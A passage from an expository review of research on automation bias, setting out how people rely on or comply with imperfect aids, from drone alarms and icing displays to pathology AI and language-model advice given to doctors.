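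Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, applied this approach to people flying simulated drones. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, added eye tracking. In that study, 39 student pilots followed a route, searched for targets and watched for ten system failures. Some had no aid and others had a perfect one. The remaining two groups had unreliable aids. One aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

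| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay before first look, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Failures detected, when not busy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The delay is measured from the start of the failure for pilots without an aid and from the alert for the others. As predicted, pilots looked at the gauges more when the aid missed failures, and were slower to look after an alert when it gave false alarms. With false alarms, they also took about 18 seconds longer to respond to a failure than with the perfect aid. Looking later accounted for only about 11 of those seconds, so they presumably spent the rest checking whether the alert was genuine.

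When the pilots were busy, those with either unreliable aid detected fewer failures than those with no aid. This was true of pilots with the miss-prone aid even though they spent more time looking at the gauges. Each group had only about ten pilots, and each pilot faced only ten failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Wickens and colleagues cited research suggesting that such aids stop being useful below about 70% reliability, and both aids were 60% reliable. The 70% threshold is not far from the 80% implied by Skitka's results, although the tasks and ways of counting failures differed.

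### False alarms affected both responses

False alarms seemed to have a wider effect than Meyer's distinction implied. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with the perfect aid, although nearly every failure triggered an alert. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), with many more errors and a continuous second task. Thirty-two students followed a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read.

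The experiment had 80 trials, with a failure in half of them. One aid signaled all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. Another gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Each was right on 48 trials, or 60%. The students knew which kind of error their aid made, so those with the false-alarm-prone aid could safely ignore the gauge until an alert, and those with the miss-prone aid could act on every alert without checking.

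| | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct alerts | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Accepted false alarms | – | 35% | – |
| Accepted correct silence | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Accepted silence during a failure | – | – | 5% |
| Response time after a correct alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Students with the miss-prone aid responded to alerts as quickly as those with the perfect aid, so missed failures reduced reliance but not compliance. False alarms reduced both. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a correct alert. They also tracked the target less accurately before any alert had sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with 98 to 131 for students with a perfect aid or none. This suggests that they were still checking the gauge, even though they accepted the aid's silence 92% of the time.

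The acceptance rates imply that students gave the right answer on about 82% of trials with the false-alarm-prone aid and 89% with the miss-prone one. Both scores are far above the 60% that either aid would have achieved under full automation. But although students corrected most of the false-alarm-prone aid's mistakes, they were worse at distinguishing failures from normal readings than students with no aid.

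These students accepted only 35% of false alarms, whereas Skitka's students followed 65% of wrong directives. Several differences could explain this. Nearly half of the alerts in Dixon's experiment were false (32 of 72), while Skitka's aid was wrong only occasionally. Dixon's students also knew to expect false alarms, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right. Over-reliance may be a greater danger with an aid that is rarely wrong, and frequent false alarms can lead people to doubt or ignore correct alerts.

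Dixon and colleagues offered three possible reasons why false alarms affected reliance as well as compliance. Frequent alerts may be distracting. False alarms may be easier to notice than missed failures, and so do more damage to people's general trust in the aid. Or people may look at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert more quickly, although the slow responses in this experiment suggest that any such strategy did not work.

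In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) examined the second explanation by making the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. Trust fell by similar amounts whether the aid was prone to false alarms or misses, but compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone aid.

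The similar fall in trust fits the idea that false alarms did more damage in earlier experiments because they were easier to notice. It also means that researchers could not have told from a trust questionnaire whether people were ignoring alerts or over-checking during silence. Meyer's distinction predicts the difference in behaviour, but that difference doesn't establish that compliance and reliance are independent. Dixon's students also accepted silence more often with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one, even though false alarms had made them check the gauge more than users of a perfect aid.

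## Experiments that vary how much is automated

In the alarm experiments, the aids did the same job but made different kinds of error. Other researchers have held an aid's error rate constant and varied its job, from describing a situation to recommending an action or carrying it out.

### The four stages

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that a system can take over work at four stages. In a hospital, for example, these might be:

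- *Gathering information*: the system draws a doctor's attention to abnormal readings.
- *Analysing information*: it combines the readings into a diagnosis.
- *Choosing an action*: it recommends a treatment.
- *Acting*: it delivers the drug through an automatic pump.

A system can also do more or less of the work within a stage, for example by recommending one treatment or listing several. It is more automated if it reaches a later stage or does more within a stage. But one system might make the whole diagnosis and leave the treatment to the doctor, while another takes the doctor's diagnosis and chooses the treatment. Researchers have no agreed way to say which is more automated.

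There is reason to expect a wrong recommendation to do more harm than a wrong diagnosis, although both can lead to the same mistake. A user who receives a diagnosis still has to work out what to do, and may notice while doing so that the symptoms don't fit. That step can be skipped when the aid gives only a recommendation. To check the recommendation, the user has to reason backwards from the action to a situation that would justify it, and several situations might justify the same action. The difference should disappear if the diagnosis leaves only one sensible action and the user accepts it without question.

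### Status information against recommendations

In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. An aid gave some of them status information about each aircraft and others a recommendation. Both improved performance by similar amounts when the aid was right, but the recommendations reduced performance more when it was wrong.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) ran a more realistic test with 27 airline pilots, who each flew 20 simulated landing approaches. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight, and not at all in four. Pilots have to know where the ice is because a stalled wing generally calls for lowering the nose and a stalled tailplane for raising it. Nine pilots had a status display that showed where the ice was, nine had a command display that recommended a response, and nine had no aid. Both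 displays were right 70% of the time.

Pilots did better with accurate information from either display than with no aid, and worse with inaccurate information. Inaccurate information was especially harmful with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A progress report on the project by Bragg, Basar and colleagues, including Sarter (2002), combines the results for the two displays. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

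If those rates apply to all the approaches, the aids did more harm than good overall. An aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in 39% of cases:

.7 × .18 + .3 × .89 = .39

The aid would have to be right more than 83% of the time to reduce stalls below the unaided rate of 30%. Skitka's experiment with students gave a threshold of about 80%, although the two tasks have little in common and both estimates are rough.

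Pilots would have had trouble checking either display. In a survey of regional airline pilots by Bragg and colleagues, 93% of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots cannot see the tailplane on some aircraft, and they can see little outside at night. This may be why even the status display could make pilots perform worse than they did without an aid.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable to command displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues thought a command display might be better for an urgent problem such as a stall, even if it led to some wrong actions, and a status display might be better if the pilot has more time or a wrong action would be very serious.

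An invented example shows how urgency and reliability affect the choice between a command display and a status display. Suppose that the command display prevents two more stalls than the status display in every 100 cases where both are right, and causes 20 more in every 100 cases where both are wrong. If p is the chance that they are right, the command display is better only if 2p > 20(1 − p), so p must be above about 91%. If the situation were more urgent and the pilot had hardly any time to turn a diagnosis into an action, the command display might prevent ten more stalls instead of two, and the threshold would fall to about 67%.

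The icing experiment did not isolate the effect of recommendations. The status group saw where the ice was, while the command group saw only what to do, so the command group had less information about the situation as well as more direct advice. A display with both might have helped pilots notice a recommendation that did not fit the situation.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied what the aid did and how reliable it was in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Their 18 participants decided which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. One version of the aid only organised the relevant information. The other three recommended actions, each in a different form: a ranked list of every option, the best three options, or only the best one. The aid was right 80% of the time in some sessions and 60% in others.

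Correct advice made decisions faster. With the 80% reliable aid, errors in any of the three recommending versions reduced accuracy more than errors in the version that gave only information. With the 60% reliable aid, errors in the information version also reduced accuracy. Whether the aid recommended actions at all therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it offered one option or many. The results also suggest that people can lose the protection of choosing for themselves if their information is wrong often enough.

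### Combining 18 experiments

These experiments were small and others gave conflicting results, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing what they call the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. According to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, the effect is that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

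Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and by result, counting statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then calculated Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a better result, −1 if every increase goes with a worse one, and 0 if there is no overall tendency. For workload, a negative value means people found the task less demanding with more automation.

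| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −.34 |
| Workload reported by the user | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

The evidence that more automation improves routine performance was strong, while the evidence that it reduces workload and *situation awareness* (knowing what a system is doing and what is likely to happen next) was of borderline statistical significance. In a simulated robotic-arm task, Li, Wickens and colleagues found that each higher degree of automation improved routine performance, lowered workload and reduced awareness. But two of the 11 experiments that measured awareness found that it improved with more automation.

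Averages of τ do not show how large these effects were. A one-second improvement and a one-minute improvement receive the same rank if both are statistically significant. The researchers therefore could not calculate how many failures would cancel out the routine gains, although this can be calculated for Skitka's students.

The trade-off was sharpest where the system began to choose actions instead of only analysing information. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average τ was about +.7 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay familiar with the situation and can take over more easily. This resembles the *generation effect* in memory research, in which people better remember material they produced themselves.

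The figure of −.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with values of −.82 and −1. Both experiments came from Manzey's group in Berlin, and one was a study of sleep loss. The boundary is still plausible, and the experiments on wrong recommendations support it.

A breakdown is also different from wrong advice. The analysis defined a breakdown as a complete failure after which people had to do the task manually, so users would normally know that the aid had stopped working. It counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness. The analysis used only the icing experiment's result for routine performance, so none of its averages include the harm that inaccurate displays did to pilots.

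Even within one laboratory, the degree of automation can affect the two kinds of failure differently. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the source of the −.82 value, the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three versions of the aid. More automation can apparently make people worse at working unaided without making them noticeably more likely to accept the aid's mistakes. However, with only 42 aided students, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

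### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Students or other novices took part in most of the 18 experiments. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer assistance. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

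Jamieson and Skraaning had reached similar conclusions in an earlier presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), which reanalysed four control-room studies. In one, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators had to help when something failed. Experts searched the records and identified 17 cases in which operators had probably lost track of the plant. After examining these cases more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the decline in performance they had expected was absent.

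In another of the four experiments, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did not detectably worsen performance after failures. The evidence that they did no harm is weak, because the published statistics suggest that only about six people took part, and Jamieson and Skraaning noted that most of them were engineers rather than licensed operators.

Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned whether the degree of automation means much in a working plant. A team of experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, and the two researchers tried to confirm the classification by counting what the automatic controllers, safety devices and operators did. They could justify almost any order, depending on what they counted and for how long. This is a good reason to doubt comparisons between whole plants or whole scenarios. It is less of a problem for the icing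 experiment, where one group saw a location and another saw a recommended response.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 experiment was not a proper test, and made five objections:

- The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, and not in the computer system that was helping the crew.
- The measure of awareness asked which readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
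- The operators themselves reported more difficulty staying involved when more of the procedure was automated, as the lumberjack effect predicts.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The objection about the valve matters most for over-reliance. An aid that is working properly should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the result is little evidence of what the crew would have done if the aid had recommended the wrong step. The operators' own reports are less persuasive, because people can find a task harder to follow without performing it worse. In a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion.

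Jamieson and Skraaning were also sceptical for a more general reason. They had argued in an earlier exchange that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so designers cannot safely predict performance in a control room from laboratory results. In their presentation, they identified four of the 18 experiments as reasonably realistic. A higher degree of automation improved routine performance in one of these, made no difference in two and reduced it in the fourth, so even the benefits of automation are less certain outside the laboratory.

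Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, which used professional pilots in a moving simulator, was the one with the improvement, and it also found the clearest harm from wrong information. The control-room results are therefore a reason to doubt that more automation always leaves professionals less able to cope with a failure. They cast little doubt on the finding that wrong recommendations can be worse than wrong status information, because the control-room experiments did not test this.

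Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, compared levels of automation for an emergency procedure. They gave participants a second task and measured workload and trust with questionnaires and physiological recordings. Those measures can help determine whether automation makes the work easier, but not whether people would catch a wrong instruction.

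### Why choosing differs from diagnosing

People can usually check a diagnosis against a fact. For example, an inspection after landing would show whether there was ice on the tailplane, even if nobody could see it at the time. A recommendation also depends on facts, but it depends on what the user wants as well.

Suppose a driver has to catch a ferry in 60 minutes. The bridge route always takes 50 minutes. The tunnel route takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 100 minutes on the tenth, an average of 46 minutes. A planner that minimises average travel time would recommend the tunnel, giving the driver a one in ten chance of missing the ferry. The planner's model of the traffic is perfect, but its advice is misplaced for this driver because it suits somebody who makes the same journey every day and has no fixed appointment.

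A status display using the same traffic model would show travel times and the risk of a delay, so the driver could choose the bridge. Inspecting the roads later would not show that the planner had been wrong. Whether the driver caught the ferry would also be poor evidence, because on nine days out of ten the tunnel would have got the driver there with time to spare.

Non-unique models are especially troublesome here. A developer might use drivers' past choices to infer what they want. But if the faster route was nearly always the more reliable one, a model that values only speed and a model that values only reliability would predict those choices equally well. They would give different advice to the driver with a ferry to catch. Neither more traffic data nor more records of the same kind of journey would help the developer choose between them. The developer would need to ask drivers about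 their priorities or find cases where speed and reliability conflict, and different drivers might still give different answers.

The pilots in the flight-planning experiment disagreed about the storm near Dallas, perhaps because they had different priorities or different expectations about the weather. An aid would have needed assumptions about both to recommend one route, but it could have forecast the storm's movement without any assumptions about the pilots' priorities.

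The distinction between facts and goals is not always clear. A sepsis alert depends on the threshold the hospital chose, even though it looks like status information. Equally good models can disagree about facts, as the epidemic models did. In some tasks, everyone has the same goal, and the diagnosis more or less determines the action.

Icing is one of those tasks. No pilot wants to stall, so a disagreement about goals can't have caused the extra harm from the command display. A better explanation is that pilots skipped the step between diagnosis and action, or that they lacked information about where the ice was. The air-defence and targeting experiments also scored people against answers the researchers had fixed in advance. These experiments support caution about recommendations, but they do not test the argument about goals. To test it, researchers would have to give people advice that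 was right for one set of priorities and wrong for another, and see whether they noticed when it did not match their own priorities.

### Systems that act without a person

Most of these experiments compare ways of dividing the work between a person and a system. Few include full automation with nobody able to intervene. Even the highly automated nuclear plant depended on operators to deal with failures.

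*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared pilots' performance in a simulated attack mission under manual control, partial automation and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Both automated versions reduced the pilots' errors in a tracking task, and pilots responded faster in a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The researchers concluded that pilots should keep control over weapon release. The faster responses are evidence that leaving people a decision can keep them alert for their other work. The study does not establish whether the pilot or the computer makes the better decision about the weapon. That would require comparing their choices when the computer has identified the wrong target.

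The icing results lack this comparison, so they don't show whether pilots using the aids did better or worse than the system would have done alone. The pilots stalled in an estimated 39% of cases. Suppose the system had carried out its own recommendations, with the same 70% reliability, and every wrong response had led to a stall. It would have stalled in 30% of cases if every right response had prevented a stall, and in about 43% if right responses had failed as often as they did for pilots with accurate information.

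## Experiments with machine-learning and language-model advice

In most of the experiments so far, researchers scripted the aid's mistakes. An aid that learned its task from data makes mistakes that nobody planned, and its developers may not know where to expect them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how 28 pathology experts responded to such an aid.

### Reversals and anchoring in pathology

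Experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before a DNA test, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Each expert judged 20 images alone and judged them again two weeks later with a neural network's estimate on the screen. The network was trained on one collection of breast-cancer images, and the study used images from three collections. The network's estimates were highly accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

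Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias and anchoring. They counted automation bias when an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after receiving a wrong estimate. An answer was right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate. An expert can move halfway towards the aid's estimate without crossing the 25% line, for example from 50% to 60% after seeing 70%, or can cross it with the same halfway shift, for example from 20% to 30% after seeing 40%.

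The aid reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image. But in 38 of the 560 aided judgments (7%), experts switched from a right judgment to a wrong one when the advice was wrong, and in only 29 did they switch from a wrong judgment to a right one when the advice was right. Judged by the 25% line, the advice seems to have made slightly more answers wrong than it corrected.

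The 7% is a share of all aided judgments, including those where the advice was right or the expert's initial judgment was wrong. The rate must have been higher among experts who were initially right and then received wrong advice.

On anchoring, the final estimates were approximately a weighted sum of the expert's own first estimate (.55) and the aid's (.44). Roughly equal weights are sensible when two sources are independent and equally good, so this is not a mistake in itself. More worryingly, the experts still moved toward the aid's estimate, though less strongly, when it was worse than their own.

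No group judged the images twice without the aid, which weakens both results. People don't give identical estimates two weeks apart, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. The anchoring weight is also probably too high. Someone who ignored the aid and looked again would tend to give an estimate near the true percentage, as would a reasonably good aid, so the two estimates would be correlated even if the aid had no influence.

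### Time pressure and experience

Time pressure did not make reversals more common, with 19 in 280 judgments both with and without the countdown. The reversed estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it), but with so few cases and such a wide spread, the difference could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that hurried experts relied more on the aid. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the aid) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance rose from .48 to .54 with the countdown, a statistically significant difference. Of the earlier studies that Rosbach and colleagues reviewed, some found more reliance under time pressure and others found less. A ten-second countdown also differs from the usual pressure in a pathology department, which comes from a backlog of cases.

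Experts' reliance on the aid fell by about .06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over fifteen. Only two of the 28 experts were in the lowest band, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. Relying less on the aid also means losing some of the benefit when its advice is right.

*Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) describes a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. The researchers had set up the system to give wrong ratings for some of the mammograms. The radiologists were about 80% accurate when the AI's rating was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 22% among inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists, and to 45% among very experienced ones.

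Without a score for readers working unaided, those figures don't show how much the wrong ratings lowered accuracy and how much the correct ones raised it. Still, even the most experienced readers misjudged more than half of the cases that came with a wrong rating.

### Doctors and language models

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an aid that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then uses a language model to write an answer with citations. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The researchers did not plant any errors.

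CORA raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The published counts are detailed enough to work out the results separately for right and wrong advice:

| | Answers | Doctors alone | Doctors with CORA | CORA alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 73% | 90% | 100% |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% | 0% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |

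The doctors did much better with CORA than without it, but not as well as CORA would have done alone. They gave the right answer on 31 of the 92 occasions when CORA was wrong, and a wrong answer on 67 occasions when it was right.

Working alone, the doctors were also less accurate on the questions that CORA got wrong (52%) than on those it got right (73%). This overlap in errors makes the doctors less able to correct CORA, but it also limits the harm from its wrong advice, because they would have missed many of those questions anyway.

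Right advice added about .16 correct answers per question, and wrong advice removed about .18. If those rates stayed the same, the doctors would do better without CORA only if it were wrong more than about 47% of the time. The corresponding figure for Skitka's students was about 20%. The doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may be one reason wrong advice lowered their accuracy less.

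Doctors were much more likely to accept CORA's advice when at least one cited source seemed to support it. When a doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 with it. When a doctor had been wrong and CORA was right, the doctor accepted the advice in 17 of 50 cases without apparent support and 93 of 121 with it.

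Relying on the citations was generally reasonable, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most doctors found a supporting source, compared with 66% of the others. The problem was sources that seemed to support a wrong answer. However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. They told the doctors to judge the sources regardless of whether the answer was correct, but doctors who were already persuaded by an answer may have read its sources more generously.

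A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

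Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given flawed recommendations in three of six cases scored 73.3%. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the second group's score on the flawed cases was about 62% (2 × 73.3 − 84.9). NEJM Clinician reported in its summary of the trial that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

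The trial had no unaided or untrained group. Wrong advice still misled some trained doctors, though the training may have helped. A 2026 trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again planted errors in three of six cases, this time with ChatGPT-5.1. Adding accuracy ratings to the advice raised scores by 7.6 points, so doctors without the ratings had room to improve even with a newer model.

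Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), some of the 50 doctors had access to a language model, but it did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only conventional resources. The doctors with access either did not get the model's best answers out of it or got them and did not use them.

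Later results are more encouraging when doctors using a model are compared with doctors alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with a language model, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Again, the pair was not clearly better than the model alone. The pooled evidence is limited. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies, only two of which measured the accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation. Those two suggested that doctors with a model were right 1.59 times as often, but the confidence interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether the model helped or harmed accuracy.

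### How this advice differs from that of older aids

A pilot who knew that the flight planner treated forecasts as certain could have predicted its failure, but users of a language model have no such rule to reason from. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because the systems answer expert-level science questions yet struggle with some simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in an image. A doctor who has watched a model solve a hard case can't assume it will solve an easy one, which makes it harder to tell right advice from wrong.

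The older aids also did one job each, whereas a language model answers whatever its user asks, so testers cannot measure a single accuracy for it in advance. The user's question can itself rest on a mistake. If a doctor asks how to treat pneumonia in a patient who really has a blood clot in the lung, the model might give excellent advice about pneumonia that is wrong for this patient.

Open-ended advice can also be partly right. In the Pakistani trial, reviewers scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. A doctor could have accepted a model's diagnosis but rejected the test it recommended, or the reverse. The accept-or-reject formula does not cover these cases.

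The aid in Skitka's experiment told students which button to press, and a gauge showed whether it was right. A language model can also give a well-written argument for a wrong answer, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) says this fluency makes its advice more credible. Chanda's results on citations fit that idea, but neither Chanda's study nor the Pakistani trial tested it directly by giving doctors the same wrong answer with and without written reasons. *AI Consilium* cites a related experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

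A learned model can also give an answer without showing how close it came to a different one. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes a model that assigns a bone-marrow cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and 48% of being something else, but displays only "plasma cell". A diagnosis of myeloma, a blood cancer, requires that at least 10% of the marrow cells be plasma cells, so a few such answers could change the diagnosis. Haematologists disagree about borderline cells, so some of a model's "errors" are disagreements with one expert's label. The same problem affects any study that scores answers by which side of a cutoff they fall on, as the tumour-cell experiment did.

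### Pairs against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. This puts accuracy, speed and quality on one scale.

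In October 2026 the same team published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI. AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers, and the system updates itself as new papers appear. An agent built on a different company's model checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no errors, but the team considers its audits too small to settle how accurate the system is.

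| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly older, non-generative | Generative only |
| Comparisons | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 comparisons) |

Both analyses found that AI helps people, but that a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. The larger loss in 2026 doesn't show that pairs are getting worse, because the confidence intervals overlap (−0.39 to −0.07 in 2024 and −0.52 to −0.18 in 2026), the tasks differ, and the 2026 figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The comparison is also slightly biased against pairs. When the person and the AI are about equally good, chance puts one of them ahead in any given experiment, and the pair is compared with that higher score.

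The average combines two opposite results. In the 2024 data, human-AI pairs did better than either alone (*g* = +0.46) when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone (−0.54) when the AI was better. In one of the included papers, Cabrera and colleagues found both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, below the AI's own 73%.

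Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Another possible reason is that, under Lehner's formula, a more accurate aid is harder to improve on even for users with equally good judgment. Both explanations may be true, and both imply that stronger models will help people more but be harder for people to improve on. In the 2026 analysis, the gain over people alone was larger where the AI outperformed them, which fits the first part of that prediction. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its experiments presumably used models much weaker than those available in late 2026.

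The type of task also mattered. In the 2024 analysis, the effect of pairing people with AI was negative for tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (−0.27) and positive for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The positive effect rested on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can divide up creative work, supplying the idea and leaving the routine parts to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose. Consistent with this, the 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task.

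Relative ability may also explain some of this difference. In the 2026 data, AI was much better than people at decisions and about as good at creative tasks, and human-AI pairs have more trouble outperforming the AI alone when it is much better than the person. These comparisons between studies can't separate the two explanations.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments underestimate what human–AI pairs can achieve. They re-examined all 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were correct. People in such a study have little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. Compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, the pairs' average result was −0.17 without feedback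 and +0.12 with it, although neither figure is clearly different from zero.

None of those studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about them could explain the difference. People sometimes lack feedback outside experiments too. A radiologist who dismisses a shadow on a scan may not learn what happened to the patient until a year later, or may never learn.

### Inflated error rates and missing consequences

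Researchers can study an aid's failures only if it fails often enough. In the Pakistani trial, they put errors into half of the recommendations one group received. How often wrong advice does harm depends on how often it occurs as well as how readily people follow it, so a percentage from such a trial can't be applied to a clinic.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists worked with and without an AI system. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 aided observations (2.3%), and 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Those 12 are 0.2% of all aided observations, compared with 7% in the tumour-cell experiment, but 10% of the observations in which the AI was wrong. For CORA, the figures are 2.3% of all answers and 18% of the wrong advice. Harm was rarer in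 the lung trial mainly because the AI was rarely wrong.

Spichak describes a 2023 study in which forty clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Since only 3.6% of the aided diagnoses were wrong, automation bias accounted for fewer than two errors per hundred diagnoses, while the aid prevented about nine.

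Older medical experiments found broadly similar results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review in which people reversed right judgments after wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. They also cite a pooled estimate, from fields including heart traces and drug administration, that wrong advice makes a wrong judgment 26% more likely. If doctors working alone were wrong 20% of the time, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, a 2019 study by David Lyell, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera, linked prescribing errors to how well people verified medication alerts.

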